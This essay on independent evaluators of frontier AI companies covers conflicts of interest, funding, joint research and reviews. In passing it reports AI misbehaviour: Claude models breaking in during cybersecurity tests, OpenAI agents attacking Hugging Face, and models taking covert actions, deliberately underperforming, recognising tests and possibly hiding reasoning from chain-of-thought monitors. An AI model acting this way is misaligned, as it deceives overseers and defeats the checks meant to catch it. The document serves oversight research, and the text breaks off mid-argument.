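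Four months later, Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. The press soon reported that Google, a major customer, planned to stop working with Scale. OpenAI also wound down its work with the company, though it had begun doing so before the deal. These reactions mainly concerned Scale's business of supplying training data, which can reveal what a developer is trying to teach its next model. But an evaluator holds equally revealing information, such as the weaknesses of an unreleased model, so its clients would have a similar reason to leave if one of their rivals invested in it.

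The same question may soon arise for Hugging Face. Anthropic said in October 2026 that it was in early discussions with the company about evaluation. A month earlier, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used in advanced AI, had agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* (2026) notes that Nvidia also develops its own AI models, called Nemotron. If both arrangements go ahead, a company that sells competing models will own one of Anthropic's evaluators.

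The purchase is not yet complete. Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the US Justice Department was asking how the deal would affect Nvidia's competitors, and that the companies expected to complete it in the first half of 2027. The department is concerned about Hugging Face's role in distributing AI models, not its possible work as an evaluator. Nvidia has promised that Hugging Face will keep supporting a range of chip and AI companies, but the promise does not cover who at Nvidia could see confidential evaluation results.

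Hugging Face has other ties that could make it look partial. In 2026 it signed a letter, along with Meta, Microsoft and other companies, urging the US government not to place undue limits on open-weight models, which, unlike Claude, anyone can download and modify. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that July, so OpenAI might question its neutrality in any comparison with Anthropic. Hugging Face is still fit to evaluate Claude, and its experience hosting and testing many companies' models could be very useful, but readers should know about these ties.

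Anthropic's rule against evaluators holding its shares does not address who owns the evaluator. A contract could cover this by requiring the evaluator to announce a proposed sale, pause its access and return or delete confidential material if the new owner is a competitor. Accenture, which owns Faculty, does business with Anthropic, but the concern there is more about payment than rivalry.

A company that hopes a developer will buy it might be reluctant to embarrass that developer. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information that thezvi describes, but Goodfire turned the idea down because it thought it could do more good on its own. Nonprofits such as METR and Transluce have no shareholders who could profit from a sale, which makes this less of a problem for them, though developers can still hire their staff.

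### Ranking developers

Customers and governments would like to know which developer is safest. A developer that comes last in a ranking has a good reason to stop cooperating, and its rivals will probably quote the result in their advertising. METR avoided inviting such comparisons in its *Frontier Risk Report*, and a new evaluator may choose to do the same.

Ranking developers can penalize those that give evaluators more access, which is a better reason for caution than keeping developers happy. Suppose two companies each have 20 serious safety problems. An evaluator finds 12 at the company that gives it broad access and only 4 at the other, where its access is much narrower. A ranking based on these numbers would make the more open company look three times as dangerous, although the two are equally safe. Developers would learn that they could improve their ranking by showing evaluators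 less.

Current access is uneven enough to cause this problem. METR has employee-like access at Anthropic, while the first phase of its work at OpenAI covers misaligned behaviour in a single large training run. If METR found more problems at Anthropic, that would not show that Anthropic was less careful. Marking companies down for secrecy, as AI Lab Watch did, creates the opposite risk, because a company with good but undisclosed safeguards may get a poor score.

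Evaluators can still make fair comparisons when they have the same access to each company. The easiest way is to run identical tests on public models, with the same tools and budget. Readers will learn little from the results about what happens inside each company, but a newcomer can produce them without special access. Comparing unreleased models is harder. For example, Transluce's agreement prevents it from publishing results about OpenAI's internal-only models.

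An evaluator can also check every company against the same fixed standard without ranking them. It might report whether each company monitors its internal AI agents and whether outsiders have tested that monitoring. Readers could then compare companies on the points they care about, and no developer would come last merely because the others had improved. Refusing to compare developers at all would protect the careless ones, since customers could not reward a company for doing better.

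### Leaving room for other evaluators

An established evaluator can crowd out newcomers without meaning to. Developers already know its staff and trust its security, so they may see no reason to start again with another. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, told an Anthropic employee in an online discussion that METR did not want to discourage people from starting competing organisations or to "camp the space". Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, had separately written that there was a need for at least one widely respected outside organisation of this kind, and ideally several.

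METR did not have enough staff to promise every leading developer a thorough evaluation at short notice, but Barnes thought developers' reluctance to share access and information was a bigger obstacle. If METR had a formal arrangement with a developer but could not carry out an evaluation, she expected both sides would usually say publicly that METR was responsible. This would be fair to the developer and would show newcomers where there was work to do.

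Developers have mostly divided the work by subject. SecureBio is reviewing chemical and biological risks at Anthropic, and Faculty's planned work there includes adversarial testing, Reuters reported. At OpenAI, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in one training run, and Apollo will study whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse the models' internals. ITPro quotes OpenAI as wanting "diverse expertise and approaches".

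Specialisation makes good use of scarce experts and helps newcomers enter the field. A small group cannot match METR across every risk, but it might know more about one of them. Specialisation can also leave some work that no evaluator covers. thezvi points out that none of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments.

Having two evaluators cover the same subject costs more but can catch mistakes. Suppose each has a 30% chance of missing a serious problem. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that both miss it is 30% of 30%, or 9%. The benefit shrinks if both use the same tools or the same incomplete data from the developer, and it disappears if they always make the same mistakes. A second evaluator is most useful when it chooses its own methods and asks for its own data.

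Irregular's faulty tests in 2026 show the danger of relying on one supplier, because a weakness at Irregular affected four developers. A second evaluator running similar tests on a separate set-up might have noticed that something was wrong, although it would also have needed to check its own internet connection.

Adding evaluators may not improve scrutiny, because they may compete for the few places that developers offer, and a developer could choose whoever accepts the weakest publication rights. Mother Jones objected that OpenAI could set different terms for each of its four assessors, with very different amounts of time and access. Apollo has four months and Transluce has six weeks, so a disagreement between them might only reflect what each had time to examine. The minimum conditions that evaluators jointly issued in September 2026 could make it harder for developers to use competition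 between evaluators to get weaker terms, but only if newcomers also refuse to accept less.

A new evaluator can both specialise and duplicate. It could spend most of its time on a neglected risk and the rest repeating one important test by an established evaluator, using its own tools. The established evaluator could help by publishing its methods and refusing exclusive contracts. If their results differed, the two evaluators could compare set-ups and look for the cause, provided their agreements with the developer allowed them to talk to each other.

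## Collaboration: joint research, reviews and work inside the company

A developer has more reason to give an evaluator access when the developer benefits from the work. In August 2026, for example, while collecting records of its models' cybersecurity tests to share with METR, Anthropic noticed that its July search had missed a set of test runs in which the models also had internet access. Those runs led it to the fourth break-in by a Claude model.

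Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review more closely, and Claude found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. Anthropic therefore learned something important just by preparing its records for an outsider. Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that METR has since begun investigating the incidents.

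Developers also give more general reasons for cooperating. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments protect the company against blind spots and help other people trust its tests. In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said METR's work on the speed of AI progress gave the public an independent view of something hard to see from outside.

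A developer that mainly wants public trust will prefer an evaluator people have heard of. A new evaluator has a better chance with a developer that wants to find its own mistakes, provided the evaluator has a skill the developer's staff lack.

### Joint research on covert misbehaviour

In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI studied whether training could make models less likely to scheme. Their paper, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, measured "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model written principles and has it reason about them before it acts. The principles in this study prohibited covert actions.

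The researchers then gave the models 26 evaluations that were very different from the training examples. On these, o3's rate of covert actions was 13% before the training and 0.4% after it.

The researchers also warned that the models might have behaved better partly because they recognised the tests. The models' reasoning often mentioned that someone might be evaluating them. Covert actions became less common when the researchers made the models more aware of this, and more common when they made them less aware.

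For example, suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test and misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't. If it recognises half of the tests, it will misbehave in 5% of all tests. If training teaches it to recognise 95% of them, that rate will fall to 0.5%, even though the model still misbehaves 10% of the time when it thinks it isn't being tested. The study's figures could reflect both this effect and a real improvement, and the researchers could not say how much each contributed.

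Neither organisation could easily have done the study alone. Apollo had experience designing tests for scheming, while OpenAI had the models and the means to train them. The study gave OpenAI a promising training method and a warning not to trust the test results too much.

Apollo Research found signs in 2026 that GPT-5.5 often recognised alignment tests. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this awareness among three reasons why testing only the finished model is not enough.

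### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

A reviewer can also improve a developer's argument without training or testing a model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's case that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. Anthropic had considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model hiding weaknesses in code or corrupting the training data of later models.

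Anthropic gave a small team at METR the full draft in August 2025. The team also saw a review by Anthropic's stress-testing staff, samples from Anthropic's alignment tests, and internal evidence about whether Opus 4 had reached a threshold for dangerous autonomy. Anthropic let METR ask Apollo what it had seen when testing an early version of the model.

METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions it wanted the company to confirm. One was that training had not penalised the model for writing misaligned thoughts in its chain of thought. This mattered because Anthropic's case relied partly on the model being unable to hide its reasoning on complex tasks. If a developer penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to keep the intentions and stop writing them down.

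Anthropic at first indicated that the amount of this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR uncovered this weakness in the argument by asking a follow-up question, which took far less work than a new experiment would have.

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. It mainly objected that Opus 4 could in theory do a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would miss. It was also unconvinced by trials in which auditors had found bad behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. The behaviour in those trials was broad and easy to trigger, so the auditors' success was weak evidence that they would notice something rare or subtle.

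The review process changed the report considerably. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. These figures do not show exactly how many problems Anthropic fixed, because METR added some issues during the review and raised others informally. METR also recommended putting less training pressure on models' reasoning, and said Anthropic had suggested promising steps toward this for future models.

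In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. But it thought the model's ability to recognise tests might have weakened Anthropic's alignment assessment, which had already missed some minor misbehaviour. METR said it was more confident because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Such evidence is useful for a review, but it isn't available when a developer first decides whether to release a model.

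The disagreement was sharper in May, when METR criticised Anthropic's staff survey on whether Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that the most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 1% would have chosen the same answer as one who thought it was 49%.

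Five of the 16 employees initially gave other answers. Anthropic asked them to clarify, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it based this on its own tests and on the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any important field. It also thought Anthropic was wrong to focus on full automation, because models that did all the engineering and ran all the experiments could greatly speed up AI progress even if humans still chose the direction. METR suggested tracking earlier signs, such as research spending and improvements in algorithmic efficiency.

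In the November assessment, METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident the cause was not faster growth in the computing power used for training.

On average, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. That figure may be unreliable, since METR had argued in May that people are poor judges of how much AI affects their own work. The test scores behind METR's estimate are stronger evidence, although Anthropic supplied those too.

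In its reviews of October 2025 and of March, May and November 2026, METR agreed that the overall risk was low. The reviews have therefore affected Anthropic's arguments more clearly than its decisions about which models to release. This may be because the risk was low each time. The relationship will face a harder test when METR thinks a model is too dangerous and Anthropic wants to use it.

### Reviewing tests that an outsider cannot repeat

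OpenAI asked for a different kind of review before it released its gpt-oss models in 2025. The models were open-weight, so OpenAI could not take them back if someone modified them for a dangerous purpose. To estimate the worst case, OpenAI fine-tuned a version to be as capable as possible in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

Few organisations outside the leading developers have the infrastructure and expertise to repeat this work, so OpenAI invited METR and other outsiders to check its methods and results. The review took several weeks, during which OpenAI shared records of the tests and details of the fine-tuning.

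According to OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, the outside reviewers made 22 recommendations in total. OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked as most urgent. It changed the fine-tuning process as a result and gave reasons for rejecting the others. METR published its own summary in October 2025 (listed in its *Updates*), so readers do not have to rely only on OpenAI's account.

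This kind of review suits a small evaluator with strong technical knowledge and little computing power. The reviewers could notice that a test was missing or that the fine-tuning was too weak. But they would have had little chance of finding a mistake in a part of the experiment that OpenAI did not share.

Individual specialists can contribute in a smaller way. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave a panel of biology experts a model that did not refuse requests and asked them to try their own scenarios. The experts scored how much the model would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice. A newcomer with a background in biology could start with this kind of work, though it only informs OpenAI's judgement rather than producing an independent one.

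SecureBio's work at Anthropic combines specialist knowledge with a review of the company's argument. METR, which said it lacked expertise in chemical and biological weapons, did not review those sections of the February 2026 report. SecureBio's pilot review described how an outsider with access to the private data behind Anthropic's judgement could reach public conclusions.

The public evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1 shows why such a review could be valuable. Only three experts gave Anthropic feedback on how much the model could help with chemical weapons. In one automated biology test, the model had a budget of one million tokens, worth roughly $50, while human participants had two to three hours. Outside reviewers estimated that the humans had 2 to 10 times the resources, so the model might have done better with a larger budget. SecureBio could ask Anthropic to rerun such a test and judge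 whether the experts had asked the right questions.

### Judging a fix you helped to design

Outside staff found weaknesses when they stress-tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's monitoring systems. An evaluator that finds a weakness often has an idea for fixing it, and the developer will want to hear it. If the developer adopts the idea, the evaluator may later have to assess its own fix.

An evaluator that tests a fix it recommended may be reluctant to admit that its advice was bad. Even an honest evaluator can miss a flaw in the fix, because it may bring the same assumptions to the test. Suppose it recommends a monitor that looks for suspicious plans in an agent's written reasoning. If it then tests the monitor only on agents that write their plans down, the monitor will do well, but it could still miss an agent that acts without writing down its plan.

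Apollo faces a version of this problem at OpenAI. It helped develop and test a method for reducing covert actions, and also evaluates OpenAI's models for scheming. The 2025 paper openly describes the main weakness in its result, which is encouraging. Still, readers would have more reason to trust the method if researchers outside the study tested it on tasks that neither Apollo nor OpenAI had designed.

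METR's 2025 review raised a similar issue. A few METR employees had given informal feedback on early drafts of the sabotage report before the official review began, and Anthropic made further changes in response to the review. METR's published assessment therefore covered a report that METR had helped to improve. METR disclosed the early feedback and the later changes, but readers could not see all the original problems.

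In 2026 METR handled this better. For the reviews published in March and May, it wrote one version about the report it originally received and another that took account of Anthropic's revisions. It recommended that readers use the first version. With both, readers could see how well Anthropic had argued before METR helped and what changed afterwards.

A new evaluator can copy this with little effort by saving the developer's first draft and writing down its own main criticisms before discussing them. This will not record advice that staff gave in conversation before the formal review, so the evaluator should also keep a list of that advice and tell readers about any that affected the final report.

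### When cooperation becomes too close

METR's reviewers and Anthropic's staff used a shared Slack channel, which made it easier to ask questions and correct misunderstandings. The channel also gave Anthropic's staff more opportunities to influence what METR did.

METR considered testing Anthropic's monitors on its own collection of examples of AI misbehaviour. After consulting Anthropic's researchers, it concluded that this was unlikely to be useful because the examples did not match what the monitors were meant to detect. That reason seems sound, but an evaluator should be careful when it drops a test on the advice of the company it is assessing, and could first get a second opinion from a colleague who has no relationship with that company.

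Close cooperation can also leave an evaluator dependent on a few of the developer's employees. They know which records exist, who understands those records, and what the evaluator has forgotten to ask. If one of them leaves, the evaluator may lose access to information that its contract doesn't guarantee.

This problem came to public attention when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's response to it.

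According to Korbak, OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

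Balesni said OpenAI told him that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied. In a letter, the three researchers said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

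Wang gave a different account. She said OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had previously needed access to the inbox for her work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove that access afterwards.

OpenAI denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. It said an investigation had found that all three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and it described a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they had discussed in their letter. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI told NPR that they had violated policies more than once and that the problems went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment.

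The public evidence is not enough to decide who is right. OpenAI has not described the alleged violations in detail, which may protect confidential information but also makes the allegations hard to answer. The researchers know what they did but may not know everything the investigation found.

Even if OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals, they could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators. Employees who do not know what Korbak did wrong cannot be sure of avoiding the same mistake, so their safest course is to tell evaluators as little as possible. Balesni said some former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders, according to CNBC (2026). Evaluators might therefore miss information that those people would otherwise have shared.

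Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI replied that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and its November agreements included METR, so that fear did not come true. The agreements do not show, however, whether OpenAI's staff feel free to speak to the assessors.

### Protecting the evaluator and its contacts

In their letter, the researchers asked for "well-defined internal procedures" for working with independent experts. An evaluator could propose these before a project begins. The procedures might specify which employees may talk to the evaluator, which subjects they may discuss, and who can approve the release of a sensitive document. They should also cover what happens when someone shares too much by mistake.

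OpenAI says it is "extremely forgiving" of mistakes that employees make in good faith. It could write this into the agreement by promising not to punish an employee who promptly reports an accidental disclosure. The evaluator could promise to delete the material and record that it had done so. This would protect OpenAI's secrets while giving its staff a clearer idea of what they can safely do.

Such procedures could become too restrictive. If every conversation needs approval, managers will know who is telling the evaluator about problems, so evaluators also need a way to hear from staff without going through the staff's managers.

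During its 2025 review of Anthropic, METR asked Anthropic to show employees the company's answers to the assurance checklist so that they could notice any errors. It also asked to interview staff who had not yet seen the answers. Anthropic advertised for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time METR published the review, it had managed to interview only one employee, who did not substantially contradict Anthropic's answers.

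One interview provides very little assurance. If one employee in 20 knew about a problem, an interview with a randomly chosen employee would have a 5% chance of reaching someone who knew. With 15 interviews, roughly the number METR held for its November 2026 assessment, the chance would be about 54%. That person would also have to be willing to talk, and employees who volunteer may differ from those who stay silent.

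METR also asked whether anyone had reported wrongdoing internally in connection with the risk report. Anthropic said it had received no reports that it was breaking its safety policy on sabotage risks. This is mildly reassuring, but employees who don't trust the reporting system won't use it. A private channel to the evaluator would help only if the company could not find out who used it and had promised not to retaliate.

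An evaluator can reduce the risk to its own judgement by using separate teams, one to help a developer design a fix and another to test it without seeing the first team's conclusions. An evaluator too small for two teams could ask another evaluator to test the fix, if the developer agrees to share the necessary information.

Rotating staff also helps, and written tools can help new people learn a developer's systems faster. METR's checklist for Anthropic was similar to one it had used with OpenAI for GPT-5, so a new reviewer could start with questions that had already proved useful. The new reviewer should still be free to add questions, since a checklist leaves out whatever its writers overlooked.

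Disclosure is the easiest remedy for a new evaluator to adopt. The evaluator can list any advice it gave the developer, any tests it dropped after discussions with the developer, and any staff who have worked there. Readers can then decide how far to trust the findings, but they cannot know what a less involved evaluator would have found. When an important safety claim depends on a fix the evaluator helped design, someone else should test that fix.

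## Who pays the evaluator, and what payment does to its findings

An evaluator that pays its staff from a developer's fees has a reason to please that developer, even if it discloses all the advice it gave. An evaluator struggling to cover next month's wages may also accept bad publication terms that it could refuse if it had a year's income in the bank.

### Who can stop paying

Evaluators get money from donors, developers, governments and investors. Several proposals would add a common fund that collects money from many companies and uses it to pay evaluators.

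| Source of money | Who can stop paying | Why they might stop |
|---|---|---|
| Donations | A foundation or a wealthy individual | New priorities, investment losses or doubts about the evaluator's work |
| Developer fees | The company under evaluation | An unwelcome report, a cheaper competitor or a budget cut |
| Government contracts | An agency, a minister or a legislature | An election, a spending cut or a change of policy |
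| Investors | The firms that would fund the next round | Slow growth or too few paying customers |
| Common fund | Member companies if payment is voluntary, or the legislature if it is compulsory | A dispute over costs, or lobbying against the fund |

Developer fees give the company being evaluated the most direct way to punish a bad report, because it can decline to renew the contract. Donors usually have no AI product to protect, but an evaluator may depend heavily on a single donor. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about $48 million from one foundation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), between 2022 and October 2026, which is more than 95% of the donations for which Epoch gives an amount. If the foundation stopped giving, Epoch would have to replace nearly all of that income at once.

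Donations also take time to raise. In December 2024, a year and a half after its launch, Apollo Research (2024) was still looking for donors who would commit at least $1 million a year, and its leaders were spending a lot of their time on fundraising. Apollo had already received large grants, including one of $2,178,700 described in Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support*. A grant like that can pay for a small team, but it doesn't let an evaluator promise someone a job for five years.

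Governments usually pay evaluators for a defined piece of work. METR, for example, gets a small part of its income from advising the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. A government client has less reason than a developer to want a flattering result, though it may be more lenient with a company whose investment it hopes to attract.

### METR's refusal of developer payment

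METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". It used to be open to gifts from AI companies' staff, as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding. Staff often own shares in their employer, so under the old rule almost half of METR's funding could have come from people who would lose money from a damaging report.

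METR can follow the stricter rule because its donors are unusually generous. Its first large-scale funding came through the Audacious Project, which brings donors together to support ambitious work. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the project raised about $38 million for a collaboration between METR and the research organisation RAND, including about $17 million for METR. METR's funding commitments in 2026 came to roughly $71 million, and few new evaluators could raise even a tenth of that.

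METR needs so much money partly because it competes with developers for staff. It says that assessing developers' increasingly complex safety arguments takes people who might otherwise work for them. METR offers base salaries "competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page, and has said that soaring pay at AI companies limits its recruitment. Developers can therefore raise an evaluator's costs without paying or threatening it. If they double their salaries, a nonprofit evaluator has to find more donors or lose some of its best staff.

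METR still depends on developers for free tokens. METR's *Featured Research* lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the suppliers. The theft of about $600,000 in credits in March 2026 shows how valuable free tokens can be. With enough donations, METR could buy tokens for public models at the normal price. But donors can't buy it access to unreleased models, so refusing fees reduces a developer's influence over METR without eliminating it.

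The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that some critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, question METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. This answers the charge that Anthropic funds METR, but an Anthropic investor who doesn't work there could still be a donor. METR could address this by asking its largest donors to declare any stakes in the companies it assesses.

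An evaluator can itself own shares in AI companies. Epoch invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, and argues that gains would give it more money when its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge for a research institute. But an evaluator with the same investments would profit when investors felt confident about AI, and its own reports could shake that confidence.

METR's finances also don't determine who controls its text. It evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, but Tom's Guide notes that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final version.

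### Apollo's case for payment

Apollo Research takes the opposite view on fees. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it argues that evaluators deserve fair compensation, as in larger and better-established industries, and says it generally asks for the market price. Epoch also tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants do, so that it doesn't subsidise its partners. A donor might reasonably ask why a charity should pay for safety work that a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could easily afford.

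Apollo has four rules to limit the conflict of interest:

- It refuses work if the payment depends on the outcome.
- It takes no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, apart from the contracts for that work.
- Anyone with a financial interest in a company stays out of that company's evaluation.
- It refuses work that would misrepresent its research.

These rules deal well with bribes and shareholdings. They do less about the pressure to win repeat business, because a developer can pay the full fee for a critical report and hire someone else next time. Limiting how much of an evaluator's income may come from one developer would help. An evaluator can survive losing a client that provides 10% of its income, but probably not one that provides 60%. A newcomer with only two clients could not meet a strict limit at first, but it could publish the share of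 its income that comes from each.

In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, the same legal form as Harmony Intelligence. It had said since 2023 that it might make such a change. Apollo Research (2026) explains that demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and would be hard to meet as a nonprofit. The new company bought its intellectual property from the nonprofit at a price set by an outside valuer. It raised money from investors led by the venture firm 50Y to build safety products, starting with tools that monitor AI agents. Philanthropy will continue to pay for some of its research and governance work.

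Investors expect growth, and much of Apollo's would come from selling products to companies that build or use advanced AI agents. Apollo also evaluates some of those companies. To protect its mission, Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and is allowed to put the mission before other considerations. It will reserve a second if the board grows to six.

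The first of these directors is Daniel Kokotajlo, a well-known writer on the dangers of AI who advised Apollo in 2024. He can warn the other directors and the public if he resigns, but the other two can outvote him on any question that needs only a simple majority. The arrangement would be stronger if he could veto certain decisions, such as a contract that gives a developer control over Apollo's findings.

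### Accenture and Anthropic

Faculty, the paid evaluator that Anthropic chose in September 2026, has much closer commercial ties to the company through its owner, Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in independent evaluation over five years. That figure covers building capacity in general, so it doesn't show how much Anthropic will pay Accenture in fees.

The two companies were already partners, having formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group in December 2025. Anthropic (2025) said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. Accenture also uses Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, more widely than any other customer, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Accenture therefore earns money by helping clients adopt Claude, and a report that Claude was unsafe could deter some of them.

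On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter on what makes an embedded evaluator independent. They said evaluators should not have "other significant commercial business" with the developer, a condition Accenture doesn't appear to meet. They also ruled out ownership or control by AI companies and payment that depends on the findings, but nothing public suggests that Accenture breaks either rule.

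Anthropic agrees that direct payment is not a good permanent system and says the money should eventually come from governments or a pooled fund, but that the work is too urgent to wait. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* adds that Anthropic plans to try different funding arrangements with different evaluators in the meantime. In September, for instance, Anthropic and METR were discussing pilots that METR would fund itself. If Faculty and METR studied the same question separately, outsiders could check whether the paid evaluator tended to reach more favorable conclusions.

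Anthropic defends its choice of Accenture by saying that the firm knows how businesses use AI in practice and will use this knowledge in its evaluations. Faculty's experience is also relevant, since it tested models before Accenture bought it. But Accenture could offer the same expertise while separating evaluation more clearly from sales, for instance by barring Faculty's evaluators from bonuses tied to sales of Claude and having them report to someone outside the business group.

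The agreement is not exclusive, and Accenture intends to evaluate other developers too, which would make it less dependent on Anthropic's evaluation fees. However, its other clients may raise the same objection. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) noted that Accenture had announced a similar business partnership with OpenAI days before the one with Anthropic. Having two such partners makes Accenture less likely to favour one over the other, but leaves it with a general interest in reassuring customers about AI.

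By October, Anthropic was saying that evaluators should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture, with revenue of about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year, could survive without Anthropic. Faculty's evaluation team may not be able to, and its staff will know which client pays for their work.

### Two warnings from benchmarking

Benchmarks are standard tests for comparing models, and the people who run them face some of the same pressures as evaluators. Epoch published FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for it and owned the problems, but Epoch did not disclose the funding until December 20, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on the benchmark. No earlier model had scored more than 2%.

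OpenAI also had access to the problems and most of the solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known OpenAI was involved. Tamay Besiroglu, then one of Epoch's leaders, said the contract had stopped Epoch from disclosing the partnership earlier, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. To check future scores independently, Epoch was preparing a separate set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

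There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke its promise. But a developer can benefit from a test without training on it, for example by trying several versions of a model on the problems and releasing the one that does best. The secrecy did more damage than the payment itself, because outsiders who knew about the funding and access would have read the o3 score more cautiously.

Epoch is now much more open. It lists its work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, promises to disclose sponsorship and data access agreements with industry, and looks for projects in which it has full editorial independence. Before signing a contract, a new evaluator should insist on the right to disclose its funding. It should also tell question contributors who will own their questions.

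The other warning concerns Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard run by LMArena. Users see two anonymous answers to the same question and vote for the better one, and the votes determine each model's score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that a few large developers could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. It found that Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

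Luck alone can make this practice misleading. If a developer submits 27 equally good versions, and chance typically moves each score up or down by about 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. A competitor that submits one version gets no such boost. New votes after the release would remove the boost, but the developer would still have learned what kind of answer voters prefer.

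Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the arena, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. They recommended limiting the number of private versions and preventing developers from withdrawing scores. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which builds models that compete on the leaderboard, so they had an interest in the outcome too.

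LMArena disputed some of the figures and said the paper's simulations were flawed. It pointed out that it had published its policy on testing unreleased models a year earlier, and said it tried to accept every developer's requests within its capacity. It argued that a developer that chose to submit fewer models had not been treated unfairly. But an equal right to submit models mainly helps companies that can afford to build dozens of them. An evaluator can avoid this problem by publishing every score and the number of versions each developer tested, whether or not anyone has paid it.

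### When honesty pays

A simple model shows how fees can tempt an evaluator to hide a problem. Suppose an evaluator has found one and must decide whether to report it. If it does, the developer will stop hiring it with probability *q*, and the evaluator will lose its yearly fee, *F*, from then on.

Future money is worth less than money today, partly because the contract might have ended anyway. The discount factor, *d*, measures this. If *d* is 0.8, a dollar next year is worth 80 cents now, a dollar the year after is worth 64 cents, and so on. All the future fees together are worth *F* × *d*/(1 − *d*) today.

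If the evaluator hides the problem, there is a chance, *p*, that it will come out anyway. The evaluator then suffers a loss, *R*, from lawsuits, departing clients and damage to its reputation. Honesty is the better financial choice when the expected loss from hiding the problem is greater than the expected loss from reporting it:

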